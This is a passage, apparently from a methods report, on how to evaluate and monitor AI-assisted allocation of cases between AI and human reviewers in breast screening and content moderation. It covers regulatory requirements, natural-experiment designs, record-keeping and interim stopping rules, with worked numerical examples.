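2. **Silent running.** Silent scoring of current scans shows whether the rule sends the expected share of today's patients to each kind of review, and whether the software works. A technical fault like GEMINI's would be far more dangerous if the hospital had already reduced its human review.
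3. **Protected paired use.** A radiologist reads low-review scans with AI advice and records a decision as if she were the only reader. A second radiologist then reads each scan before the result goes out. The hospital learns how often the second reader finds something the first missed, although the first knows that a colleague will follow.
4. **Live randomisation.** The second reader really is absent in the adaptive arm, at first only in the disputed range. This is the first stage at which the trial itself reduces anyone's protection, and so the first that needs equipoise and a rule for stopping if it does harm.

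### European Union law

Software that looks for cancer is a medical device, so a trial in the EU must comply with both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The AI Act classes such software as high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own over-reliance on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

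Neither article specifies how many readers are needed. The Act's requirement that two people verify a result applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. An allocation rule that leaves one radiologist in charge can therefore comply if she has the time and authority to disagree with the AI. It is less clear whether later audits would be enough oversight for an AI that clears scans alone.

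These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and those for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and some uses in courts, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reports that the amendment also limits certain AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The European Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027, so investigators planning a long trial cannot yet know exactly which duties will apply at its end.

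#### Real-world testing

The AI Act exempts research on AI systems before they reach the market, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). Article 60 has separate rules for such tests. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the Omnibus extended these rules to high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The extension has applied since 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*).

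Under Article 60, the provider needs an approved testing plan, qualified people to oversee the test, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may last six months, with one possible extension of another six. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the main exception is for law enforcement. A long screening trial with opt-out recruitment would therefore fit these rules poorly.

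Many trials of allocation will fall outside Article 60 because they use software already on the market. The rules that apply then depend on the software's intended purpose. If the manufacturer sells it to support two readers, a trial that uses it to replace one of them may count as a clinical investigation outside that purpose and so fall under the device regulation's rules on authorisation and consent. The EU's regulation on drug trials allows simplified consent in some cluster trials, but the device regulation has no equivalent. EU data protection law also restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, which could cover an AI that clears scans alone.

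### United Kingdom and United States law

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. A trial with NHS patients needs approval from a research ethics committee and the Health Research Authority. If the software lacks the required marking, or the trial uses it for a new purpose, the manufacturer must usually notify the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, 60 days in advance. In England and Wales, the Health Research Authority can allow researchers to use confidential patient information without consent, on the advice of its Confidentiality Advisory Group. That permission does not authorise a change in anyone's care. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions but kept stricter ones for decisions based on health data.

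In the United States, the Common Rule governs federally funded research, and the FDA regulates device trials whoever pays for them. Both let an ethics board waive consent for minimal-risk research if the study could not practicably be done otherwise and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. The FDA has allowed this for device trials in general only since January 2024.

A trial of a device that poses a significant risk needs FDA approval before it starts. Some diagnostic devices are exempt, but only if another established method confirms the diagnosis, and it would be hard to argue that an AI that clears scans alone meets this condition. Federal mammography rules also require a qualified physician to interpret each examination. An American breast-screening trial could therefore randomise whether there is a second reader, but it could not leave the AI as the only reader.

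## Natural experiments when allocation cannot be randomised

An organisation may already allocate cases by a non-random rule, or an ethics committee may have refused a trial. The organisation's records can still contain a natural experiment, in which something other than random assignment by a researcher sends similar cases to different decision-makers. This could be a cut-off on a score, a change of policy, a hospital's choice of start date or a busy afternoon. None of these is truly random, so each analysis needs an assumption to replace randomisation and some way to check that assumption.

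### Regression discontinuity at the allocation threshold

If a rule sends every case with a score of 60 or more to a person, the AI decides a case that scores 59.9. These two cases are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in results at 60 probably comes from who made the decision. Regression discontinuity measures that jump. Palomba and colleagues write it as

τ_RD = lim(*k*↓κ) E[*T* | *K* = *k*] − lim(*k*↑κ) E[*T* | *K* = *k*],

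where *K* is the score, κ is the threshold and *T* is 1 if the final answer is right. The first limit is people's accuracy as scores fall towards the threshold, and the second is the AI's accuracy as scores rise towards it. The difference is the average effect of giving a case at the threshold to a person instead of the AI. This holds only if the accuracy that each of them would achieve changes smoothly with the score, without a jump of its own at κ (the continuity assumption).

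The method does not require human answers for automated cases or AI answers for deferred ones, so it suits a hospital that stored only the answer it used. It still requires the ground truth for cases on both sides of the threshold, so the selective labels problem remains.

#### A worked example

An online platform sends posts that score 60 or more to moderators and lets the AI decide the rest. A high score means a person is more likely than the AI to be right. An expert panel later determines the right answer for 4,000 posts with scores between 50 and 70.

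| Score | Who decided | Posts | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 55 | AI | 1,000 | 92% |
| 55 to 60 | AI | 1,000 | 88% |
| 60 to 65 | Moderator | 1,000 | 91% |
| 65 to 70 | Moderator | 1,000 | 89% |

1. Between the midpoints 52.5 and 57.5, the AI's accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, or 0.8 per unit of score. Extending this line to 60 gives 88 − 2.5 × 0.8 = 86%.
2. Between 62.5 and 67.5, the moderators' accuracy falls by 0.4 per unit. Extending this line back to 60 gives 91 + 2.5 × 0.4 = 92%.
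3. The estimated effect at the threshold is 92 − 86 = 6 percentage points in favour of the moderators.
4. The standard error is about 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 10.2.

Comparing all the moderators' decisions with all the AI's would show no difference (90% each), because the moderators had the harder posts. Comparing only the two groups next to the threshold would show a difference of 3 points, because the posts still differ in difficulty within those groups. The straight lines correct for this but make the estimate less precise. A randomised comparison of 4,000 posts would have a standard error just under 1 point, and the discontinuity design needs about five times as many posts to be as precise.

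The result supports lowering the threshold slightly, but it does not show how far. Moderators judged no posts scoring below 60, so there is no data on their performance to support moving the threshold to 45, where the two lines would meet if both continued. The discontinuity at 60 provides even less information about posts that score 10, so it cannot justify automating these easy posts, even though they may be the main reason for using the AI.

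#### Seven deferring systems on five datasets

Palomba and colleagues estimated τ_RD, the effect of deferring a case to a person at the threshold, for seven deferring systems at nine thresholds each, using one synthetic dataset and four real ones. The synthetic results show that an effect measured at the threshold can be very misleading when applied to other cases. When the most accurate system left 20% of cases to the AI and deferred the rest, deferral raised accuracy on the deferred cases by 20 percentage points on average, but at the threshold it lowered the chance of a correct answer by 36 points. When the AI handled 60% of cases, deferral at the threshold raised that chance by 49 points.

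The system's overall accuracy was highest between these two settings, where the local effect was not significantly different from zero. This is as expected in theory, because at the best threshold accuracy should be the same whether a person or the AI decides a case at the threshold. An estimate near zero may therefore mean that the threshold is in the right place, but it does not mean that people and the AI are interchangeable for cases away from the threshold.

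Most estimates on the real datasets were not significant. On the hate-speech data, only one of the 63 estimates was significant, a gain of 35 points from deferral when the AI handled 90% of posts. The researchers attribute this to small test sets, of about 900 to 5,000 cases each, and to small differences between people and the AI. Their correction for 665 tests also made significance harder to reach, because it required a *p*-value below 0.000075. Two other systems narrowly missed that threshold on the hate-speech data, with gains of 27 and 32 points when the AI handled 90% of posts.

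The continuity assumption cannot be tested directly, but analysts can look for signs that it fails:

- The number of cases should not jump at the threshold. A jump may mean that someone is adjusting scores to get a preferred reviewer.
- Characteristics fixed beforehand, such as a patient's age, should not jump either.
- Fake thresholds, where the decision-maker does not change, should show no effect.

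The galaxy images failed the first and last of these checks. Their scores were bunched around a single value, so tiny changes in score went with large changes in accuracy. Rounded scores cause a similar problem, because if a product reports only whole numbers from 1 to 10, no cases fall just below a threshold.

People may also work differently when they know the AI has passed them a case. Palomba and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people about the deferral changed their accuracy. If they do work differently, the estimate compares the AI with people working inside the adaptive workflow, not with the static baseline.

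#### A hospital alert at a score of 65

Stanford Hospital used a threshold to direct extra human attention to patients who might be getting worse. A commercial model, the Epic Deterioration Index, scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a score reached 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who were asked to discuss the patient and go through a checklist. The hospital introduced this on four wards during 2021. Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues had planned a stepped-wedge study of a deterioration model at Stanford (*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021), but four wards would have given that design very little precision.

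Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients whose highest score from the AI model fell on either side of the alert threshold of 65. The outcome was a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Among 963 patients within 7 points of the threshold, the alert lowered the risk of this outcome by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

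The checks were reassuring. Scores did not bunch at 65, and age and other illnesses did not jump there. Before the wards used the alert, the same analysis showed a non-significant difference of 2.7 points in the opposite direction. But when the window extended more than 9 points either side of 65, the confidence interval included zero. Staff also decide when to call for help or transfer a patient, so a team that had just discussed a patient might have called less often even if the patient was no healthier. The estimated effect on deaths was close to zero, with an interval from 6.4 points fewer to 5.6 points more.

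The invented screening service could expect even less precision. The 5,000 scans just below its threshold would contain perhaps ten cancers a year, and a second reader would find less than one additional cancer among them. The service could use a discontinuity to study recalls or reading time, but not missed cancers.

#### When the threshold does not fully decide

Staff overrides and other rules often give some cases the treatment meant for the other side of the threshold. In this **fuzzy** version, analysts divide the jump in the outcome by the jump in the share of cases treated. If crossing a threshold raises the share of comments that a platform deletes from 10% to 70%, and later rule-breaking falls by 3 percentage points, the estimated effect of deletion is a fall of 3 / 0.6 = 5 percentage points. This estimate applies to comments whose deletion depended on which side of the threshold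 they fell.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this method to 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software hid comments above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. User reports could lead to the removal of comments below the thresholds, and other systems could protect comments above them. Deletion reduced later rule-breaking in threads with 20 or fewer comments, including by people other than the deleted comment's author, while hiding had small and non-significant effects. The effect on other people is interference, so treating every comment as independent would have been wrong. The study avoided this by using only the first comment near a threshold in each thread.

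Like other discontinuity estimates, these results apply only to cases near the cut-off. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) describes another example. The American health system Kaiser Permanente assigned extra support after discharge to patients at medium or high predicted risk, who accounted for 80,424 of 411,507 discharges. A discontinuity analysis at that cut-off would estimate the effect for patients at the bottom of the medium group, not for the high-risk patients who might seem to need the support most. If an organisation has used two thresholds on similar cases, analysts can estimate effects for scores between them, but only if they assume that accuracy varies with the score in a similar way in both sets of cases.

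### Threshold changes and interrupted time series

When an organisation moves its threshold, a known group of cases changes from one kind of review to another. An interrupted time series fits a trend to the months before the change and measures how far later months depart from it:

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*P*ₜ + β₃(*t* − *t*₀)*P*ₜ + εₜ.

Here *Y*ₜ is the outcome in month *t*, and *P*ₜ is 0 before the change at *t*₀ and 1 afterwards. β₂ is the immediate jump and β₃ is the change in the monthly trend. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued.

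This assumption matters more the longer the series runs. *The Impact of the Swedish Care Coordination Act on Hospital Readmission*, a study unrelated to AI, estimated an immediate rise of 0.57 percentage points in readmissions and a further 0.03 points a month. By the end of the study, readmissions were 1.11 points above the projected trend. Nearly half of that comes from the monthly change, whose confidence interval included zero.

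The main threat is that something else changed at the same time, or that poor results prompted the new threshold. If a hospital sends more scans to two readers after a month with unusually many missed cancers, the number missed will probably fall the next month even if the change has no effect.

If the AI's scores are stored, analysts can use cases whose review did not change as a control group. Suppose the invented service raises its threshold from the 60th to the 70th percentile, which removes the second reader from 10,000 scans a year. Recalls among those scans fall from 30 to 24 per 1,000. Among scans with slightly higher or lower scores, whose review stays the same, recalls fall from 31 to 29 per 1,000. Subtracting this fall of 2 from the fall of 6 gives an estimated effect of 4 fewer recalls per 1,000. The same version of the AI must score the scans from both periods, or each group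 will contain different kinds of scans before and after the change.

Another check is to repeat the analysis with fake start dates. In *Impact of pay-for-performance on hospital readmissions in Lebanon*, stroke readmissions seemed to fall after a payment reform. The researchers then tried each month from December 2017 to July 2018 as a fake start date, and also found a fall for all six months from February onwards. Dates close to a real change will pick up part of its effect, so fake dates are most informative when they are well away from it.

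Many studies of AI compare one period before its introduction with one period after. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues did this with two cohorts of Danish women in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*. According to RSNA's *AI Detects More Breast Cancers*, every performance indicator improved except the share of cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which showed no evidence of change. Comparing two averages assumes that there was no trend, which is harder to defend than assuming that a trend continues.

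Such comparisons can match the results of randomised trials. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* studied 970 Swedish patients who had a thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. After AI software was introduced, the median time from scan to procedure fell from 47 to 36 minutes, and later to 35. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, a cluster-randomised trial of similar software with 243 patients, found a reduction of 11 minutes. The agreement is encouraging, although two studies in different health systems could agree by chance.

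### Staggered adoption and difference-in-differences

When only some hospitals adopt a workflow, analysts can estimate its effect by subtracting the change in the other hospitals' average outcome from the change in the adopters'. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the influence of lasting differences between the groups and of events that affect both equally. It assumes **parallel trends**, meaning that without the new workflow, the adopters' average outcome would have changed by as much as the others' did.

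A stepped-wedge trial randomises the order in which hospitals start using the AI, so parallel trends hold on average by design. In an ordinary roll-out, managers decide when to start, and a hospital may adopt the AI because it has just hired a keen specialist or because its results have been getting worse. Either would have changed its outcomes even without the AI.

#### AI for stroke imaging in England

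Researchers evaluated a real deployment in England's stroke services in this way. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, 2025) used national records of 452,952 stroke patients at all 107 hospitals that admitted them from 2019 to 2023. At 26 of these hospitals, doctors began using Brainomix 360 Stroke, software that analyses brain scans and helps identify patients for thrombectomy. The Independent gives the rates for the hospitals that did not use the software.

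| | Thrombectomy rate before | Rate after | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hospitals with the AI | 2.3% | 4.6% | +2.3 |
| Other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% | +1.0 |
| Difference | | | +1.3 |

NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) emphasises that the thrombectomy rate doubled at hospitals with the AI. But the rate also rose by 1.0 percentage point at hospitals without it, so the estimated effect is only 1.3 percentage points, or 13 more thrombectomies per 1,000 stroke patients.

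The estimate of 1.3 points depends on how one defines parallel trends. It assumes that, without the software, the AI hospitals' rate would have risen by as many percentage points as the other hospitals' rate. The other hospitals' rate rose by 62.5%, and the same proportional rise would have brought the AI hospitals' rate to 3.7%, reducing the estimated effect to 0.9 points. Both assumptions cannot hold because the two groups started at different rates. Nagaratnam reports an odds ratio of 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.43), which is closer to the proportional comparison.

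The groups could also differ in other ways. Six of the 26 AI hospitals were comprehensive stroke centres, and services that were already expanding may have been more willing to adopt new software. Comparing patients within the AI hospitals gives even weaker evidence. NHS England reports that patients whose scans were reviewed with AI were more likely to have a thrombectomy and a good recovery, but doctors may have used the software mainly for patients they already thought suitable. Overall, the evidence that the software increased thrombectomies is fairly good, but the evidence about how much is weaker. Since doctors still made the decisions, it is not evidence about adaptive allocation. By summer 2024 every stroke centre in England had AI support, so there is no comparison group for later years.

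#### Checking the trends

The usual check for parallel trends is to compare the groups in each period before adoption, when the differences between them should be steady. If there are too few data, the estimates are imprecise and finding no problem provides little reassurance. *Hospital Management Models and Cancer Care Outcomes in Brazil*, which did not involve AI, examined hospitals that changed their management at different times. The differences before the change were imprecise and varied in direction, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not establish parallel trends.

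A difference-in-differences analysis also needs a baseline from before the users adopted the AI. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared how long clinicians took to complete notes with and without AI software. In the pilot phase, the two or three clinicians who used the software finished 8.61 hours sooner than the others. After the general roll-out, 166 users finished 3.55 hours sooner than non-users. The difference-in-differences was therefore +5.06 hours (*p* = 0.337), which looks like harm although users were faster in both periods. Because the pilot users already had the software in the baseline period, the estimate measures how the users' advantage changed, not the effect of adopting the AI.

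When hospitals adopt at different times, the usual model also has the exposure-time bias found in stepped-wedge trials. Analysts can avoid it by comparing each new adopter only with hospitals that have not yet adopted.

### Workload and outages as instruments

If the allocation rule responds to workload, two posts with the same score may be handled differently, one by a moderator on a quiet day and the other by the AI on a busy day. An **instrumental variable** changes who decides but has no other connection with the outcome. If workload met this condition, analysts could use it much like random assignment.

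Suppose that, for posts with scores near 60, people wrongly decide 8% and the AI 14%. On quiet days moderators get 80% of these posts, so 9.2% of decisions are wrong. On busy days they get 20%, and 12.8% are wrong. The estimate divides the difference in errors by the difference in the AI's share:

(12.8 − 9.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 percentage points.

This is the true difference between the AI and people, but only for posts whose decision-maker depends on the workload, and only if a busy day never moves a post from the AI to a person.

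If moderators rush on busy days and wrongly decide 13% of posts instead of 8%, the busy-day error rate becomes 13.8% and the estimate rises to 4.6 / 0.6 = 7.7 points, although the AI's actual disadvantage on busy days has shrunk to 1 point. The method attributes the moderators' extra mistakes to the AI, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies the error.

Workload almost always affects outcomes in other ways too. For example, a patient whose scan arrives on a busy day may wait longer for treatment, whoever reads the scan. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, calculate how long scans wait under different arrival rates and reading speeds.

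The cases may also differ between the hours being compared. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* describes a hospital that at first used AI for fractures only at night and at weekends. The AI analysed 2,120 X-rays a month, with a fracture detection rate of 31.2%. Once the hospital used it at all hours, the AI analysed 7,533 a month, with a rate of 23.3%. If the night and weekend work stayed the same, the rate among the added daytime X-rays was only about 20%, so comparing hours with and without AI would have meant comparing different patients.

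Analysts can partly test whether workload is a valid instrument by checking cases that the allocation rule treats the same way whatever the workload, such as posts with scores so high that a moderator always decides them. If these posts also have more errors on busy days, workload is not a valid instrument. If they do not, workload could still be invalid for reasons this test cannot detect.

An unexpected software failure is a better candidate, because its timing rarely depends on which cases arrive. But an outage sends every case to people at once, lengthens the queue and may affect other hospital systems. Staff will also have become used to the AI, so the comparison measures the effect of suddenly losing the adaptive workflow. Their performance during the outage may differ greatly from performance under a well-staffed static baseline. Planned maintenance is less useful, since managers usually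 schedule it for quiet hours.

### What to record before anyone needs it

All these analyses depend on records that an organisation cannot reliably reconstruct later. Gallo and colleagues found silent test alerts in Stanford's database that they could not separate from the alerts staff received. They also could not tell which patients were receiving only comfort care at the time of each score, which made those patients ineligible for the intervention. They kept both groups in the analysis, which avoided selecting patients by outcome but probably diluted the estimated effect.

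| Record for each case | Reason |
|---|---|
| The unrounded score and the time of each calculation | Shows which cases were just above or below the threshold when someone decided |
| The threshold and the software version in use | Separates a change of threshold from a software update |
| The rule's choice, the actual decision-maker and whether the AI's output was visible | Shows how far the threshold determined what happened |
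| Every override, with its time and reason | Shows which cases people moved and why |
| Queue length, staff on duty and outages | Reveals other effects of busy days |
| Exclusions that applied at the time, such as an unreadable scan | Lets analysts apply the same exclusions on both sides of the threshold |

Recorded reasons for overrides help, but they are rarely complete. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that decision-makers may use discretion or information that the records do not contain. Adjusting for the recorded features cannot remove the resulting bias.

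### Adding a lottery near the threshold

Randomly assigning the cases closest to the threshold removes most of these difficulties and requires only a small change to the software. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* calls this a tie-breaking design. The platform in the worked example could send all posts scoring above 65 to moderators, leave all posts scoring below 55 to the AI, and assign the rest at random. As with the disputed range of scans, the organisation would randomise only cases where either choice is acceptable.

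If 2,000 posts fall in that band, about 1,000 go to each decision-maker, so the moderators' workload stays the same. According to the lines estimated earlier, moderators are right on 92% of these posts and the AI on 86%. The estimated effect is again 6 points, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 8.7. This interval is narrower than the discontinuity's, which was 1.8 to 10.2, even though it uses half as many posts, and it requires no assumption about how accuracy varies with the score.

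The lottery adds about 10 wrong decisions among 2,000 posts. Moderators no longer review about 500 posts above the old threshold, which leads to about 35 more wrong decisions, but they review another 500 below it, which prevents about 25. The result covers scores from 55 to 65 rather than only 60, and the platform can widen the band if moderators and the AI prove to be equally good at its edges. The software has to store the result of every draw so that the records distinguish posts that reached a moderator by lottery from those that a worried moderator took from the AI's list.

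## Interim looks and rules for stopping

An interim analysis is a planned look at the results while a trial is still running. The lottery near the platform's threshold may cause more wrong decisions than forecast, and the platform would want to know before the trial ends. A hospital that removes second readers has an even stronger reason to check. Interim analyses can protect patients, but each extra look raises the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one.

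### Why repeated looks inflate false positives

Suppose two arrangements are equally good and investigators test for a difference at the 5% level. If they test once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of a false positive. If they test after each quarter of the data and stop at the first significant result, a chance difference at any of the four looks can produce a false positive. According to the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of course slides, the total risk rises to 8.3% with two equally spaced looks, 12.6% with four and 19.3% with ten. With unlimited looks, a false positive is eventually certain.

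Each extra look adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk of a false positive because it includes all the earlier data. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* (Lew, Liang and Doros, 2015) estimates the risk at about 20% for four looks by adding 5% four times. That is too high, since even four independent tests would give only 18.5%.

A **group-sequential design** keeps the total risk of a false positive at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. Investigators express the result as *z*, the difference between the arms divided by its standard error. In a single test, a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. The table gives two standard sets of critical values for four equally spaced looks.

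| Look | Share of the data | O'Brien–Fleming value | Equivalent *p*-value | Pocock value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4.05 | 0.00005 | 2.36 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.86 | 0.004 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.34 | 0.019 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 100% | 2.02 | 0.043 | 2.36 |

Each O'Brien–Fleming value is 2.024 divided by the square root of the share of data available, so the first is 2.024/√0.25 = 4.05. These values make early stopping very hard, but the final test is almost as easy to pass as an ordinary one. In a worked example from the software company SAS, a trial with these values and 90% power needs at most 2.2% more participants than a trial with a single analysis. If the true effect is as large as planned, it uses on average 77% as many participants as the single-analysis trial, because it often stops early. Pocock's values make early stopping easier, but with them a final *z* of 2.2 would not count as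 significant, and Pocock himself advised against them.

The Haybittle–Peto rule is simpler and requires *p* < 0.001 to stop a trial at any interim look. *STIMULATE-ICP*, a British cluster trial of care for long Covid, uses this threshold but keeps the full 0.05 for its final test. Strictly adjusting for its six possible interim looks would lower the final threshold to 0.044.

#### A decision at the second look

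Suppose that several hospitals like the invented service run a trial with 120,000 women in each arm. They analyse missed cancers each time another quarter of the women have complete follow-up. At the second look, with 60,000 women per arm, the adaptive workflow has missed 85 cancers and the static baseline 60. For outcomes this rare, the standard error of the difference is about the square root of the total number of events, so

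*z* = (85 − 60)/√(85 + 60) = 2.08.

This gap would be significant in an ordinary test (*p* = 0.04), but its z-statistic is below the O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 2.86 for the second look, so the trial continues. It would stop at this look only if the gap reached 36 cancers.

#### Spending the permitted error

The standard values assume equally spaced looks, but committee meetings slip and patients arrive unevenly. With **alpha spending**, investigators fix in advance how much of the permitted error (alpha) they may use by each point in the trial. A common choice, for a total error of 2.5% in one direction, is

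α*(*t*) = 2[1 − Φ(2.24/√*t*)],

where *t* is the share of the planned information available and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The University of Washington slides apply it to a trial that expects 200 deaths. If the first look comes after 58 deaths, *t* is 0.29, the investigators may spend only 0.003%, and the critical value is 4.00. If the second comes after 110 deaths, they may have spent 0.25% in total, and the value is 2.81. The final value is 1.97.

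Investigators can move or add an interim look, provided that the results so far do not influence its timing. In a screening trial, information about missed cancers depends mainly on how many have since been found, so a trial can be 90% enrolled and still have very little of it.

### Stopping for harm, benefit or futility

Many doctors would object to continuing the trial in the example, because the adaptive workflow has missed 42% more cancers. An earlier look could produce a worse decision, since the trial would continue even if the adaptive workflow had missed 70 cancers at the first look and the static baseline 30 (*z* = 4.00). The O'Brien–Fleming values guard against premature claims of benefit, but they give patients too little protection when they are also applied to harm.

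The harm boundary should be easier to cross than the benefit boundary, because wrongly stopping for benefit is the worse mistake. Hospitals may then adopt a workflow that misses extra cancers for years, whereas wrongly stopping for harm returns them to double reading and loses a saving in radiologists' time. Wrongly stopping for harm also cannot lead to a false claim that the workflow is better, so it leaves that error rate unchanged and only makes a good workflow more likely to fail.

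A simple rule is to stop if *z* reaches 1.96 towards harm at any look. If the two arrangements are equally safe, the chance of a false stop over four looks is about 6%, half of the 12.6% above, because the rule counts only one direction. At the second look in the example, the boundary is a gap of 24 cancers, so the observed gap of 25 crosses it.

This argument assumes that returning to the static baseline is safe. In MASAI, double reading without AI found fewer cancers than AI-supported reading. If that is the baseline, a false stop can also harm patients, and a stricter harm boundary may be right.

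**Benefit** justifies an early stop when patients in the control arm would be seriously worse off if the trial continued. The University of Washington slides describe a trial of the drug AZT to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. After 363 of the 636 planned births, 13 babies in the AZT group and 40 in the placebo group had HIV. The *z* was 4.03, well above the O'Brien–Fleming value of about 2.7 for that stage. An adaptive workflow that saves readings and finds as many cancers does not create the same urgency, because women in the static arm lose little by waiting. A longer trial also shows whether radiologists become less careful.

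Stopping early for benefit also exaggerates the benefit, because trials tend to stop when chance has made the difference look large. After a quarter of the data, the standard error is twice its final size, so a *z* of 4.05 requires an estimated effect of 8.1 final standard errors. A trial with 90% power is planned around an effect of about 3.3 final standard errors. If it stops for benefit at the first look, its estimate will be at least about two and a half times the planned effect.

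**Futility** means the trial has little chance of reaching its goal. Suppose a trial with 90% power tests whether the workflow shortens the wait for biopsies, and *z* is only 0.5 halfway through. If the rest of the trial continues the trend so far, the chance of a significant final result is about 3%. If the rest shows the full planned effect, the chance is almost a half. The protocol has to state which assumption the futility rule uses. Lew and colleagues point out that treatment differences turn out smaller than expected more often than they turn out much larger, so a cautious futility rule may save more resources than a rule for stopping early for benefit.

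### Bayesian rules and anytime-valid intervals

Under a Bayesian rule, the investigators express their pre-trial beliefs as a probability distribution (the prior), update it with the data, and stop the trial when the probability of harm or benefit passes a set limit. In the example, the adaptive workflow missed 0.42 more cancers per 1,000 women than the baseline, with a standard error of 0.20. The probability that it misses more cancers is 98% with a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally plausible, and 93% with a sceptical prior, centred on no difference and with a standard deviation of 0.2 per 1,000. If the limit for harm is 95%, the trial stops under the flat prior but continues under the sceptical one.

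A sceptical prior makes sense for claims of benefit. For harm, it reduces safety by delaying the warning, so a flat or mildly pessimistic prior is better.

*Effectiveness of the hope groups intervention on mental health*, a cluster trial with Ukrainian parents affected by war, used sceptical priors at a planned interim analysis to decide whether families on the waiting list should get the programme sooner. A convincing effect on any one primary outcome was enough to bring it forward. This rule was defensible in a war, but it made a false positive more likely.

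Extra looks can make a Bayesian stopping rule err more often. Supporters of these rules often argue that extra looks need no correction, because the probability of harm means the same thing however often one calculates it. This is true for someone who accepts the prior, but it does not control the rule's error rate. With a flat prior and a limit of 97.5%, the rule is identical to stopping whenever *z* passes 1.96, so four looks again give about a 6% risk of error in one direction. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues, 2026) assesses Bayesian trials by both Bayesian and frequentist standards. Investigators planning a Bayesian trial should simulate it under no effect, a useful effect and a harmful effect, and report how often it stops in each case.

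An **anytime-valid confidence sequence** lets people look at the trial's results as often as they like. It is a series of intervals, one for each moment of the trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true effect. An ordinary 95% interval offers this only for a single look chosen in advance. The anytime-valid intervals are wider, and with one standard method they extend at least 3.0 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. In the example, the ordinary interval for extra missed cancers runs from 0.02 to 0.81 per 1,000, and the anytime-valid one from about −0.2 to 1.0.

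A committee that meets twice a year does better with group-sequential boundaries than with anytime-valid intervals. Anytime-valid intervals suit an online platform whose staff watch results on a dashboard every day, because they will not keep to a schedule of four looks.

### What makes adaptive workflows harder to monitor

#### Serious outcomes arrive late

MASAI's primary outcome, interval cancers, took two years to measure. The first women completed follow-up in April 2023, four months after the last woman had joined. Complete two-year results therefore came too late to prevent anyone in the trial from being assigned to a worse arm.

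Early looks have to rely on substitute outcomes, such as cancers found at screening, recalls, overrides and errors found by audit. Parsons, Basu and Stallard (2024), in *Group sequential designs for pragmatic clinical trials with early outcomes*, report that using the correlation between early and final outcomes can make group-sequential trials much more efficient. But an early outcome that predicts which patients do badly may not predict which arrangement does better. In MASAI, for instance, detection rose far more than interval cancers fell. A rise in detection is weak evidence that the workflow is safe, though a fall is a good reason to pause a trial.

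#### Harm may be confined to low-review cases

Random audits can reveal harm to low-review cases while the trial is still running. Suppose a second radiologist later reads 600 randomly chosen low-review scans a month, and a scan counts as an error if a panel agrees the woman should have been recalled. If there are no errors in 600 scans, the 95% upper limit for the error rate is about 3/600, or 0.5%.

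That is reassuring where errors are fairly common, as in content moderation. It gives almost no information about missed cancers in the invented service, where only 0.1% of low-review scans show a cancer. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, the hospitals would have to audit 30,000 scans without finding an error.

Monthly audits are also repeated looks at the data. Suppose that an error rate of 0.1% is acceptable, 0.5% is not, and three errors in a month trigger an alarm. At the acceptable rate, the chance of a false alarm is 2.3% a month, or about one in four over a year. At the unacceptable rate, the chance of an alarm is 58% in the first month and 92% within three months. This false alarm rate is too high for a rule that ends the trial, but it is tolerable if the first response to an alarm is a larger audit.

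#### People may do worse while they learn

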